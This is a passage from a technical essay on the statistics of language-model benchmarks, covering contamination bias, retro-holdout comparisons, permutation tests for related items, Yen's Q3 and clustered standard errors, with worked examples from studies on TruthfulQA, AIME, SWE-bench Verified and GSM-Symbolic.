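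A developer who knew which items had leaked could compare them with the others, but this can also fail. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic or exact duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The leak acted as a shared factor, so comparing the halves would not reveal it. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the items raised accuracy by 11.5 points on those items and by 6.5 on the rest. Comparing the two halves would show a difference of only five points, missing more than half of the gain on the copied items.

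### Comparing public items with newly written ones

Items written after the model's training data ends give the developer an uncontaminated set for comparison. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, call such a set a retro-holdout if it closely matches an existing public benchmark. They define benchmark inflation as a model's score on the public items minus its score on the retro-holdout.

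Haimes and colleagues built a new set of questions to compare with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. They covered only the non-adversarial questions in the Misconceptions category. TruthfulQA's creators had made the adversarial questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can filter new questions in the same way. Haimes and colleagues wrote the new questions without help from language models, then used four checks to see whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

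| Check | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of three models trained before TruthfulQA's release | Gaps of 1.2 to 3.3 points | No gap |
| BERT, a small language model, trained to tell old items from new | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People picking the new item out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Permutation test on the similarity of the texts | Not significant at the 5% level | Not significant |

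The new set passed all four checks, but the checks could miss real differences. For two of the three older models, the uncertainty on the accuracy gap was more than seven points, so the new questions could be several points harder and still pass. Haimes and colleagues also expect creators to revise a set until it passes, which gives a mismatched set several chances to pass. Finally, two sets that are equally hard for weak older models may not be equally hard for strong ones.

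Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models and found scores inflated by up to 16 percentage points, with inflation of 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The weaknesses in the checks could plausibly explain a gap of three or four points, but are less likely to explain one of 16. They attribute the gaps to "evaluation gaming", which covers contamination and also tuning a model towards a benchmark without training on its questions.

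Small retro-holdouts can detect only large effects. With 500 public and 500 new items, a test that shuffles the labels "public" and "new" would detect a score inflated from 70% to 75% only about half the time, but would almost always detect one inflated from 70% to 80%.

Recurring competitions supply new items that benchmark developers don't have to write. Balunovic and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, using human contestants' results to adjust for changes in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition, which is consistent with contamination.

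This evidence is weaker than the number of affected models makes it look, because all the models answered the same 30 AIME problems from each year. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, every model would benefit. Balunovic and colleagues also found similar versions of eight of the 2025 AIME problems online, so the newer problems were not entirely new.

A retro-holdout also can't detect gains that carry over to new items of the same kind, as they did on MuSR. These gains count as error only if the score is meant to measure reasoning in general rather than performance on MuSR-style problems. The same training did not improve accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles.

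### Why a wider error bar does not help

Suppose a fraction α of the items leaked and that a leak raises the model's accuracy on an item by g. Then

score = accuracy on unfamiliar items + αg + chance error.

The usual error bar describes only the last term. The middle term is a bias, which shifts the score in one direction and does not shrink as the benchmark grows. It can be large. After Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for a single pass over part of MMLU-Pro, its score on those questions rose from 16.1% to 47.5%.

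In the example where a random half of the items leaked, α is 0.5 and g is 30 points, so the bias is 15 points. The developer would report about 75% ± 3.8 points for a model that answers 60% of unfamiliar questions correctly. Even doubling the width of the interval would almost never bring 60% inside it.

A smaller leak, of 10% of the items, biases the score upward by three points, from the correct 60% to 63%, regardless of the benchmark's size. With 500 items, about 72% of the 95% intervals still contain 60%. With 5,000 items, fewer than 1% do, because the intervals are narrower and still centred on 63%. A developer could widen the intervals until they covered 60% again, but this would extend them just as far above 63%, even though the leak can only have raised the score. To correct the score, the developer needs an estimate of the bias or a new set of items that did not leak.

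## Can a permutation test find clusters of related items?

Clusters make the score vary more from one draw of items to the next but, unlike contamination, don't shift it on average, so the right remedy is a wider error bar. Before widening it, a developer who recorded the passage, source or author of each item can use a permutation test to check whether related items have related scores.

### Shuffling scores across known groups

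Suppose the benchmark has K groups of m items each. The developer works out the model's accuracy in each group and computes

F = m × (variance of the group accuracies) / (average variance of the scores within a group).

If the groups make no difference, the top and bottom of F both estimate the variance of a single score, so F is close to 1. The developer leaves the group labels in place, shuffles the scores across all the items many times, and computes the p-value as before, with F as the statistic.

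The earlier test on three blocks of four scores works the same way, and its block totals of 4, 2 and 0 give F = 9.

To see how large F should be, write ρ for the correlation between two scores in the same group, the intraclass correlation. The accuracy on m such items has variance (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), by the formula used earlier for a whole benchmark. Multiplying by m gives the top of the ratio. The scores within a group share part of their variation, so the bottom is only σ²(1 − ρ). F is therefore about

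(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ).

The numerator of this fraction is the design effect for clusters of m items, so F approximately estimates it when ρ is small. The estimate is noisy if there are few groups, because the variance of the group accuracies is then calculated from only a few numbers.

A benchmark with 500 items, 50 from each of 10 sources, and ρ = 0.02 has a design effect of 1.98, so its true standard error is 2.9 points instead of the 2.05 calculated by assuming independent items. F should be about 2.02, barely above the cutoff of 1.90 that shuffled data exceed about 5% of the time, so the test misses the clustering about half the time. The sources' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the chance error in a score on 50 items is about 6.4 points, so the real differences are hard to tell from noise.

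The table compares this grouping with other ways of grouping 500 items. Its figures are approximations calculated from the F distribution, which here closely matches the distribution produced by shuffling. They are not published results.

| Groups | ρ | Design effect | Expected F | 5% cutoff | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 items | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 | 1.90 | 49% |
| 20 of 25 items | 0.04 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 1.61 | 72% |
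| 50 of 10 items | 0.11 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 1.38 | 98% |
| 100 of 5 items | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 88% |
| 100 of 5 items | 0.30 | 2.20 | 3.14 | 1.28 | Over 99% |

The first three rows have almost the same design effect, so the usual error bar is about equally wrong in all of them, but the power doubles as the number of groups rises from 10 to 50. With 100 groups and ρ = 0.1, the error bar is only about 15% too short, yet the test usually detects the clustering. It detects this mild problem more often than the more serious one in the first row. SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks from 12 repositories, is much closer to the first row than to the last.

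Adding items from the same ten sources raises the test's power, which reaches about 95% with 200 items per source and the same ρ. But the design effect is then 4.98, so by the time the test becomes reliable, the usual error bar is less than half as long as it should be.

A developer with few groups can learn more from a range for the design effect than from the p-value. Even if F is exactly 1, which shows no sign of clustering, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the design effect is about 2.6 with 10 sources of 50 items. With 100 passages of five questions, the limit is about 1.2, which would justify ignoring the passages.

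Some benchmarks have two levels of grouping, such as questions within passages and passages within sources. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) develops a test for choosing between two such levels. Its simulations, which include a design with eight large groups of eight smaller groups each, show that a naive randomization test can fail to keep to its stated error rate. The modified test guards against the worst case but loses some power.

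### A rejection with independent items

The label test checks whether scores vary with the label. A developer who draws every item independently and reports a correct error bar can still fail it.

Suppose a question bank is half algebra and half history, and the model gets 80% of the algebra questions right and 60% of the history questions. The developer draws 500 questions one at a time from the whole bank. The scores are i.i.d., so an error bar of ±4.0 points is correct. The sample will contain about 250 questions on each subject, and the expected gap between the two subjects' scores is 20 points, with a standard error of about 4 points. A test that shuffles the scores across the two subjects will reject more than 99% of the time.

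There is no contradiction, because the test holds the labels fixed and checks whether the scores are exchangeable across them. Clusters widen the error bar only if repeating the evaluation would mean drawing whole groups of items. That depends on the sampling, which the next section covers.

A pass is easier to interpret, provided the test had enough power. If scores hardly vary with the source, ρ is close to zero, and the error bars would need little widening even to cover a repetition of the evaluation with new sources.

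### Neighbours in an embedding space

Many benchmarks have no useful labels, but a developer can try to recover the groups from the text with an embedding model. The model turns each question into a list of numbers so that questions with similar meanings lie close together. The developer finds each item's nearest neighbours, counts how often they have the same score as the item, and repeats the count after shuffling the scores among the items, keeping each item's neighbours fixed. The number of neighbours is part of the statistic, so the developer has to set it in advance.

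This can find reworded prompts that a count of exact repeats misses. In the earlier example, 40 of the 200 prompts in a safety evaluation were light rewordings of others. Suppose the model passes 70% of the prompts, and its results on a prompt and its rewording have a correlation of 0.5. If the developer compares only the 40 closest pairs, and these are the reworded pairs, about 32 should have matching results, against 23 by chance. A test at the 5% level would reject almost 90% of the time. However, the rewordings raise the standard error only from 3.2 to 3.5 points so, as with the known groups, the test can be good at finding a small problem.

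Like the label test, it can also reject when the items are independent draws. Algebra questions lie near other algebra questions, so neighbours in the mixed question bank would agree about 60% of the time instead of 58%, and the test would detect that difference on a large enough benchmark. The same will happen with any benchmark whose wording helps to predict difficulty, once it has enough items.

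A developer can remove part of this effect by shuffling scores only among similar items, such as questions on similar topics, and seeing whether sharing a source still matters. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2022) study such local permutation tests, which check whether two variables are related once a third is taken into account. Questions shuffled together still differ somewhat in topic, so the result is approximate unless the topics are exact categories.

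### An early test on language models

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) looked for related items without labels, using the scores of several models. They made a table with one row per item and one column per model. They counted two items as similar if the same models succeeded and failed on both.

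They applied this to 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks, which had 1,005 to 1,221 items each. Three have right-or-wrong answers: ANLI, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage; HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a description; and CommonsenseQA. The fourth, CNN/Daily Mail, scores summaries of news stories by ROUGE, which measures their overlap with a reference summary.

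Siska and colleagues shuffled each model's column separately, which keeps every model's average score but breaks the link between the columns. They compared the similarities of all pairs of items in the original table with those in the shuffled ones, using three measures. Hamming similarity is the share of models with the same result on both items. Jaccard similarity is the number of models that got both items right, divided by the number that got at least one right. Cosine similarity also depends on how many models got both right.

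| Statistic over all pairs | Similarity | ANLI | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Hamming | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Average | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | Jaccard | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 75th percentile | Hamming | 0.66 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 75th percentile | Cosine | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 75th percentile | Jaccard | 0.67 | 0.0009 | 0.0029 |
| 95th percentile | Hamming | 0.0009 | 0.88 | 0.0009 |
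| 95th percentile | Cosine | 0.0009 | 0.85 | 0.0009 |
| 95th percentile | Jaccard | 0.0009 | 0.87 | 0.0009 |

The repeated 0.0009 appears to be 1/1,001, the lowest p-value possible with 1,000 shuffles. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average cosine similarity was also significantly higher in the real table than in the shuffled ones. Siska and colleagues then sorted the items into clusters of similar rows, and the clusters were tighter in the real tables than in shuffled ones on all four benchmarks. On ANLI, for example, a standard measure of cluster separation was 0.52 for the real table and 0.21 for a shuffled one. They conclude that the correlation in performance across prompts is not random.

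That conclusion is right, but it doesn't show that the items are dependent draws. Some questions are harder than others for nearly every model, and shuffling the columns separately removes this shared difficulty. Suppose 12 models each have a 90% chance of answering an easy item correctly and a 50% chance of answering a hard one correctly, and a developer draws 500 items independently from an equal mixture. The table will have about 71 items that all 12 models answer correctly. After the columns are shuffled, each model still scores about 70%, but only about 7 items will have 12 correct answers. The real table has many more identical rows, so a test with a suitable statistic will reject even though the items are i.i.d.

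The average Hamming similarity has a different problem, which is that the shuffle can't change it. If a model gets r of n items right, the number of pairs on which its two results agree is

r(r − 1)/2 + (n − r)(n − r − 1)/2.

For 350 right answers out of 500, this is 61,075 + 11,175 = 72,250 of the 124,750 pairs, or 57.9%, regardless of where the right answers are in the column. The average Hamming similarity is the mean of these percentages over the models. It depends only on the column totals, which every shuffle preserves, so the correct p-value is 1 for any data. The published values of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.53 are probably due to tiny rounding errors, which would make a shuffled average look larger than the original about half the time.

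### What reweighting did to the rankings

Siska and colleagues also examined how much model rankings depend on giving every item equal weight. They scored the models on one representative item per cluster, and then on all the items, with each item's weight based on its distance to the representative. Some models moved by as many as five places in the rankings.

In another experiment, they drew 100,000 random sets of weights. A model's score could change by up to 10% on the three right-or-wrong benchmarks and up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models on ANLI swapped places under about half of the weightings.

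Independent items would produce swings of the same size. With weights drawn this way, a score of 70% on 1,200 items has a standard deviation of √(0.21/1,201), or 1.3 points, which is the usual standard error. The lowest and highest of 100,000 such scores would typically be 11 or 12 points apart. The swapping on ANLI shows that the top two models were nearly tied, which a paired test would also have shown. These results are a good reason to distrust small gaps in a ranking, but they aren't evidence of clusters.

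Siska and colleagues compared the similarity of the scores with the similarity of the text embeddings to find out why models fail on the same items. They found a significant relationship for the prompts only on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, they found one when they embedded people's explanations of why a model got an item wrong. Several of these explanations mention arithmetic errors, such as failing to add up the games a tennis player lost. Questions about different subjects can therefore be related because they need the same skill, and a test based on neighbouring texts would probably miss this.

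### Keeping the difficulty of each item

Psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological tests, has a shuffle that preserves item difficulty. It starts from the Rasch model, in which a test-taker with ability θ gets an item of difficulty b right with probability

e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

Here the test-takers are language models. If all the answers are independent once the abilities and difficulties are fixed, the probability of a complete table of results is proportional to

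exp(Σ rₘθₘ − Σ cᵢbᵢ),

where rₘ is the number of items that model m got right and cᵢ is the number of models that got item i right. Two tables with the same row and column totals therefore have the same probability, whatever the abilities and difficulties are. As *Testing measurement invariance in a conditional likelihood framework* sets out, conditioning on both sets of totals removes these unknowns from the test.

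The smallest change that preserves all the totals involves two models and two items. If model 1 got only item A right and model 2 only item B, we can swap their results so that model 1 got only B right and model 2 only A. A long series of random swaps gives a random table with the original totals. In the example with 12 models, the 71 items that every model got right would stay that way in every table, so shared difficulty could not cause a rejection.

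*Testing the Local Independence Assumption of the Rasch Model* (Debelak and Koller, 2020) builds two tests on random tables of this kind. In simulations, the tests kept their false-positive rate at the chosen level when the Rasch model was true, and they detected dependence between items more often than several alternatives did. A rejection can also mean that the Rasch model is wrong in some other way, for example because some items separate strong AI models from weak ones more sharply than other items do.

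### Residual correlation and Yen's Q3

Debelak and Koller's tests use a statistic called Q3, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. It measures local dependence, which is any correlation between two items that remains after allowing for the test-takers' ability and the items' difficulty. Each answer has a residual, the score minus its expected value. A model with an 80% chance of answering an item correctly has a residual of 0.2 if it does and −0.8 if it doesn't. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across test-takers.

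*Measuring binding effects in event-based episodic representations* describes how to get the expected values from the random tables. The average of a cell over all the tables estimates that model's chance of getting that item right, so there is no need to estimate abilities or difficulties. Calculating Q3 for each random table then shows how large it gets when the items are locally independent.

Most researchers compare Q3 with a fixed cutoff instead. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen’s Q3*, found published cutoffs ranging from 0.1 to 0.7, with little evidence behind any of them. Q3 tends to be slightly negative for independent items, so they recommend measuring each pair's Q3 relative to the average over all pairs. In simulated data without dependence, the largest value was rarely more than 0.2 to 0.3 above that average. The cutoff varied with the number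 of items and people, so they advise simulating it for each data set.

In one example, teachers rated 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine signs of hyperactivity. "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn" had a Q3 of 0.34. In 10,000 simulated data sets with no dependence, the largest of the 36 pairwise Q3 values exceeded 0.19 only 5% of the time, so the link between these two items was almost certainly real.

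A permutation test can also replace the 0.2 cutoff for Q3. In *A Q3-Based Permutation Test for Assessing Local Independence* (2016), Finch and Jeffers test whether Q3 is zero for a chosen pair of items. In a small simulation, their test controlled false alarms well and detected more dependence than the cutoff did.

A Q3 cutoff of 0.2 is too high for judging an error bar. *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* reports an average Q3 of 0.128 for pairs of questions from the same template and 0.028 for pairs from different templates. Both are below 0.2, and the paper concludes that the dependence is negligible. But a correlation of 0.1 within groups of five gives a design effect of 1.4. A better check would be to shuffle the template labels across the questions and see how often the gap between the two averages reaches the observed 0.1.

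### Local dependence in language-model benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated Q3 for five benchmarks, using results from 3,467 to 4,680 language models on each. They had already removed items that nearly every model got right and items that barely separated strong models from weak ones.

| Benchmark | Items | Average Q3 | Pairs more than 0.2 above average |
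|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, with a few exceptions that probably come from shared templates or topics. That may be good enough for their purpose of estimating a model's ability from fewer questions. It is less reassuring for an error bar, because if 2.1% of all pairs on TruthfulQA are dependent, an average item has about 13 related items. The 0.2 cutoff is also very lenient with so many models. If the models were independent, chance would produce correlations of only about 0.015, so much real dependence could lie below the cutoff.

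The models aren't independent, however. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, are modified versions or merges of a few base models. A hundred variants of one model may share the same odd mistakes, which can make two unrelated items look linked. Any test that treats the variants as independent will overstate the evidence for clusters.

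Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from that leaderboard. They tested six explanations of why items are correlated, including one general ability, a separate ability for each benchmark, and several combinations of the two. None of the six fully explained the correlations. Unlike Li and colleagues, they see this as a threat to the use of benchmarks as measuring instruments.

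Hardy and colleagues also ran a permutation check on the labels. They shuffled which items belonged to which benchmark, kept the number of items per benchmark the same, and fitted the explanations again. The more flexible explanations still fitted well, partly because flexible explanations can fit even meaningless groups. But the researchers also take the result as a sign that benchmark names don't fully show which items belong together. A developer who tested only for differences between named groups could therefore miss relations between items in different groups.

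*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places models and items on a common map, where a model is more likely to solve nearby items than its ability and their difficulty would predict. The same models therefore tend to do better than expected on items that are close together. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies Q3 to the criteria in a rubric for grading a model's responses. For each pair of criteria, it estimates the quality of a response from the other criteria only, so that neither member of the pair affects its own expected value. Errors in that estimate leave some positive correlation even between independent criteria, so the paper compares each result with simulated data.

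The error bar on one model's score can be wrong even when Q3 is low. In the example of 100 reading passages with five questions each, some passages might be hard for every model. Q3 adjusts for each question's difficulty separately, so a hard passage appears as five hard questions whose residuals needn't be correlated. But a new draw of passages could contain more hard ones, and the usual error bar doesn't account for this. With ρ = 0.3, as before, the label test would detect this clustering by passage almost every time.

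Q3 detects when a passage suits some models better than others, an effect that matters more when comparing two models. The five questions on such a passage all shift the gap between the models in the same direction, so the paired test described earlier would understate the uncertainty in that gap.

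## How much do clusters widen the error bar, and which clusters count?

Suppose the 500 items are 100 reading passages with five questions each. The earlier variance formula for exchangeable scores assumed a correlation of ρ between all pairs of items. Here only questions on the same passage are correlated, so in clusters of m items each item has m − 1 correlated partners instead of n − 1:

Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

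With ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, and the standard error rises from 2.05 points to

√(0.21 / 500 × 1.4) = 0.0242,

or 2.42 points. A correct 95% interval is then about ±4.8 points, and the usual ±4.0 contains the true value only about 90% of the time.

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, 500/1.4 = 357, so the 500 clustered questions are as informative as 357 independent ones. If ρ were 1, so that the model always got all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, the effective sample size would be 100, one for each passage.

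With K passages, the same variance can be split into two parts:

Var(s̄) = ρσ²/K + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Only new passages reduce the first part. If the developer doubles the benchmark to 1,000 questions by writing five more on each passage, the standard error falls from 2.42 to 2.00 points. Adding 100 new passages with five questions each instead lowers it to 1.71. With only the original 100 passages, it can't fall below 1.45, however many questions the developer writes.

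Clusters of unequal size widen the error bar more than equal clusters with the same mean size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to safety prompts written from a small number of templates, with m as the mean cluster size. But a cluster of k items contains k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so large clusters contribute far more covariance than small ones. The exact design effect replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, the total number of items. If one passage has 100 questions and 80 others have five each, the mean size of 6.2 gives a design effect of 1.5 at ρ = 0.1, but the exact value is 3.3.

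### Clustered standard errors

Developers don't need to know ρ to correct the error bar, as long as they know which items belong together. Miller gives the clustered standard error in a form equivalent to

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ (Rᶜ)² ],

where Rᶜ is the number of right answers in cluster c minus the number expected at the overall accuracy. A model that scores 70% overall should get 3.5 of the five questions on a passage right. If it gets all five, R is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. For independent questions the squares average 5 × 0.21 = 1.05, and 100 of them give √105/500, the usual 2.05 points. Correlated scores make very good and very bad passages more common. At ρ = 0.1 the squares average 1.47, which gives 2.42 points. The formula also works when clusters have different sizes or different correlations.

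Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask questions about passages, and MGSM has 250 math questions, each in ten languages. The last two columns are calculated from Miller's figures as if all clusters in a benchmark were the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size | Approximate ρ |
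|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,890 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 710 | 0.28 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but a much smaller effective sample size. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with about three in RACE-H, and its scores within a passage are more strongly correlated.

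### Why the correction fails with few clusters

The clustered formula estimates how much cluster totals vary, so its accuracy depends on the number of clusters. With ten clusters of equal size, the standard deviation of the estimated variance is nearly half the true variance. The estimate is also about 10% too low on average, because the formula measures each cluster's deviation from an overall score that includes that cluster.

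With one cluster, the overall score is the cluster's score, so R is zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero. With two clusters of 20 tasks each and scores of 80% and 60%, it gives a standard error of 7.1 points. The standard small-sample correction multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1), which raises the standard error to 10 points. It also replaces 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For two clusters that value is 12.7, so the interval is ±127 points, wider than the whole scale.

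MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, reject the common rule that 42 or 50 clusters are enough. They say 20 can be adequate in very favourable cases, but 200 are too few in bad ones. Unequal cluster sizes often cause problems. In simulations they cite, with 201 clusters and half the data in one of them, tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis almost 50% of the time.

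The cluster bootstrap is the resampling version of the same correction. The developer draws K clusters at random from the benchmark's K clusters, allowing repeats, and computes the average score of that sample. After thousands of samples, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. But resampling can't show how clusters outside the benchmark would have scored. With two clusters, a quarter of the samples contain only the first and a quarter only the second, so the interval runs from one cluster's score to the other's. It contains the true value only if one cluster scored above it and the other below, which happens about half the time. With one cluster, every sample is identical and the interval has no width.

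Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that neither the usual interval nor the clustered one had the right coverage on small benchmarks. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a common distribution. This model can give sensible intervals with few clusters, but the developer must specify in advance how much clusters are likely to differ. With one or two clusters, that assumption largely determines the interval's width.

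### One hundred problems from ten templates

Qiu measured these failures on real evaluation results, including some from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates variants by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu ran a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on 20 variants of each of 250 templates. He then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, varying the number of templates but keeping the same mix of difficulty levels, and compared each set's score with the score on the whole pool.

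| Problems drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, usual interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The usual interval was about ±6.8 points in every row, because the i.i.d. formula depends on the number of problems, not on where they came from. In the last row, the interval excluded the pool score about half the time. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success between problems, so a second variant of a template added little information.

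Qiu's other main test used the public results of 129 submissions, mostly AI coding agents, on SWE-bench Verified. Repositories differ much less than templates do, and ρ was only about 0.037. Qiu drew 40 of the 500 tasks at a time, either at random or from a few repositories.

| Tasks drawn | Standard deviation relative to 40 random tasks | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 0.96 | 0.91 |
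| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 1.16 | 0.00 |

The 0.53 and 0.00 are close to the values expected from the argument about resampling two clusters and one cluster. With 40 tasks from one repository, the usual interval still had a coverage of 0.83. When ρ is this small, treating the tasks as independent is much less harmful than estimating the variation between repositories from a single repository.

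### Borrowing ρ from a pilot

A benchmark with two sources can't supply a good estimate of how much sources differ, but other data can. Qiu's correction estimates ρ from a pilot and multiplies the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. The GSM-Symbolic pilot used 15 original questions, with four variants of each of their 40 templates, and Qiu checked the result on the other 85 questions. The pilot gave ρ = 0.74, so for ten variants per template the multiplier is

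√(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77.

Accounting for clusters raises the usual standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The widened intervals had coverage between 0.93 and 0.98 on the clustered GSM-Symbolic draws and 0.94 or 0.95 on the clustered SWE-bench draws.

The SWE-bench pilot required no new runs, because earlier submissions had already attempted the same tasks. Ten randomly chosen submissions were enough to predict, to within 3%, how much the standard deviation would grow for a typical submission when Qiu drew tasks from at least two repositories. Three submissions were nearly as accurate. Individual submissions varied more, with ρ between 0.007 and 0.073 for 90% of them. With 20 tasks per repository, the interval should be 6% wider than usual at the low end of that range and 55% wider at the high end. Qiu therefore advises recalculating ρ for the new system once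 its results are in.

The correction fails for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. Coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. The pilot's estimates of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions it included. A larger pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82, so a poor estimate of ρ explains part of the failure. The simple design effect may also leave out features of the sampling that matter more for pass@16, but Qiu had no formula to test this. Qiu recommends labelling these intervals as uncalibrated.

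An earlier version of the analysis made the pass@16 correction look better than it was. Qiu first split the templates within each difficulty level, but the easy and hard versions of a question come from the same original, so between 28 and 37 original questions ended up in both the pilot and the data used to check it. Splitting by original question lowered the coverage from 0.87 to 0.85 and from 0.80 to 0.76. A developer who builds a benchmark by rewording seed items should keep all versions of a seed on the same side of the split.

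### Sources that run out

The simple design effect was less accurate at predicting how much more the score would vary with ten templates than with 100. It gave a ratio of 2.77, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template draws were made without replacement and used 40 of the 85 templates at the easiest level and 30 of the 40 at the hardest, so they overlapped heavily and their scores varied less than those of independent draws would have.

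A more exact formula allows for this. Suppose the developer takes t of the T available sources and V of the N problems in each. Then

Var(s̄) = (1 − t/T) × B/t + (1 − V/N) × W/(tV) + A/(tV),

where B is the variance between sources, W is the variance between problems from one source, and A is the noise from the model's random answers. The factor 1 − t/T falls to zero when the developer uses every source. With these corrections, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49. They also explain why eight repositories gave slightly more stable scores than 40 random tasks. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so 1 − 8/10 removes most of the variation between repositories, whereas in a random draw each repository's share of the tasks is left to chance.

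These corrections are right for Qiu's target, the score on the existing pool. A developer making a claim about new templates would have to omit the corrections, because there are many more possible templates than the pool contains.

### Which groups would a repetition redraw?

A developer could group the same 500 questions by passage, author, subject or length and get a different standard error each time. Economists have the same problem. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) ask why researchers cluster wage data by state but not by gender, even though wages are correlated within both.

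Their answer is the design-based view, in which the sampling procedure and, in an experiment, the assignment of treatments determine which clusters count. If a researcher picks states at random and then people within them, another sample would contain other states, so the standard error must include the differences between states. If the researcher picks people at random from the whole country, the standard error should not include those differences, no matter how similar people in the same state are. The data can show how much states differ, but information about whether the researcher sampled states or people has to come from outside the sample.

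Clustering when it isn't needed can make error bars too wide. The 2017 version of *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* reports a simulation of ten million people in 100 clusters, with a treatment that helped in half the clusters and did equal harm in the rest. Each of the 10,000 samples contained a random 1% of the people, with treatment assigned to individuals at random. The ordinary confidence intervals had the right coverage, while the clustered ones were much too wide.

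Clustering by subject would do the same harm in the previous section's example. The 500 questions there are independent draws from a bank of algebra and history questions, so the usual ±4.0 points is correct. With subjects as clusters, R would be about +25 for algebra and −25 for history, which gives a standard error of about 7 points and an interval of ±14.

For the 100-passage benchmark with ρ = 0.1, the correct standard error depends on what a repetition would redraw:

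| What a repetition would redraw | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 new passages from a very large supply, with five questions on each | 2.42 points |
| 100 passages from a fixed collection of 200, with new questions | 2.20 |
| 500 individual questions from a large bank | 2.05 |
| New questions on the same 100 passages | 1.94 |

The correlation is 0.1 in every row, but the widths differ because each procedure treats a different share of the variation between passages as random. The same choice came up earlier with MMLU's 57 subjects, where it affected the width much more.

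For a claim about Python repositories in general, Qiu's ρ of 0.037 would give SWE-bench Verified as a whole a design effect of about 2.5 if its 12 repositories were equal in size, with about 42 tasks each. The true figure is higher because the tasks are unevenly spread, and only three repositories have 40 or more. A claim about further tasks from the same 12 repositories needs no wider error bar. For MGSM, Miller clusters by question because a new edition would have new questions in the same ten languages. A claim about languages in general would need two-way clustering, which adds the variances from the two groupings and subtracts the part counted twice, but ten languages are very few for this method.

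Experiments can create clusters too. If a developer compares two prompt templates by randomly assigning one to each passage, all five questions about a passage get the same template, so the comparison needs clustering by passage. Clustering is usually unnecessary when the developer assigns a template to each question separately.

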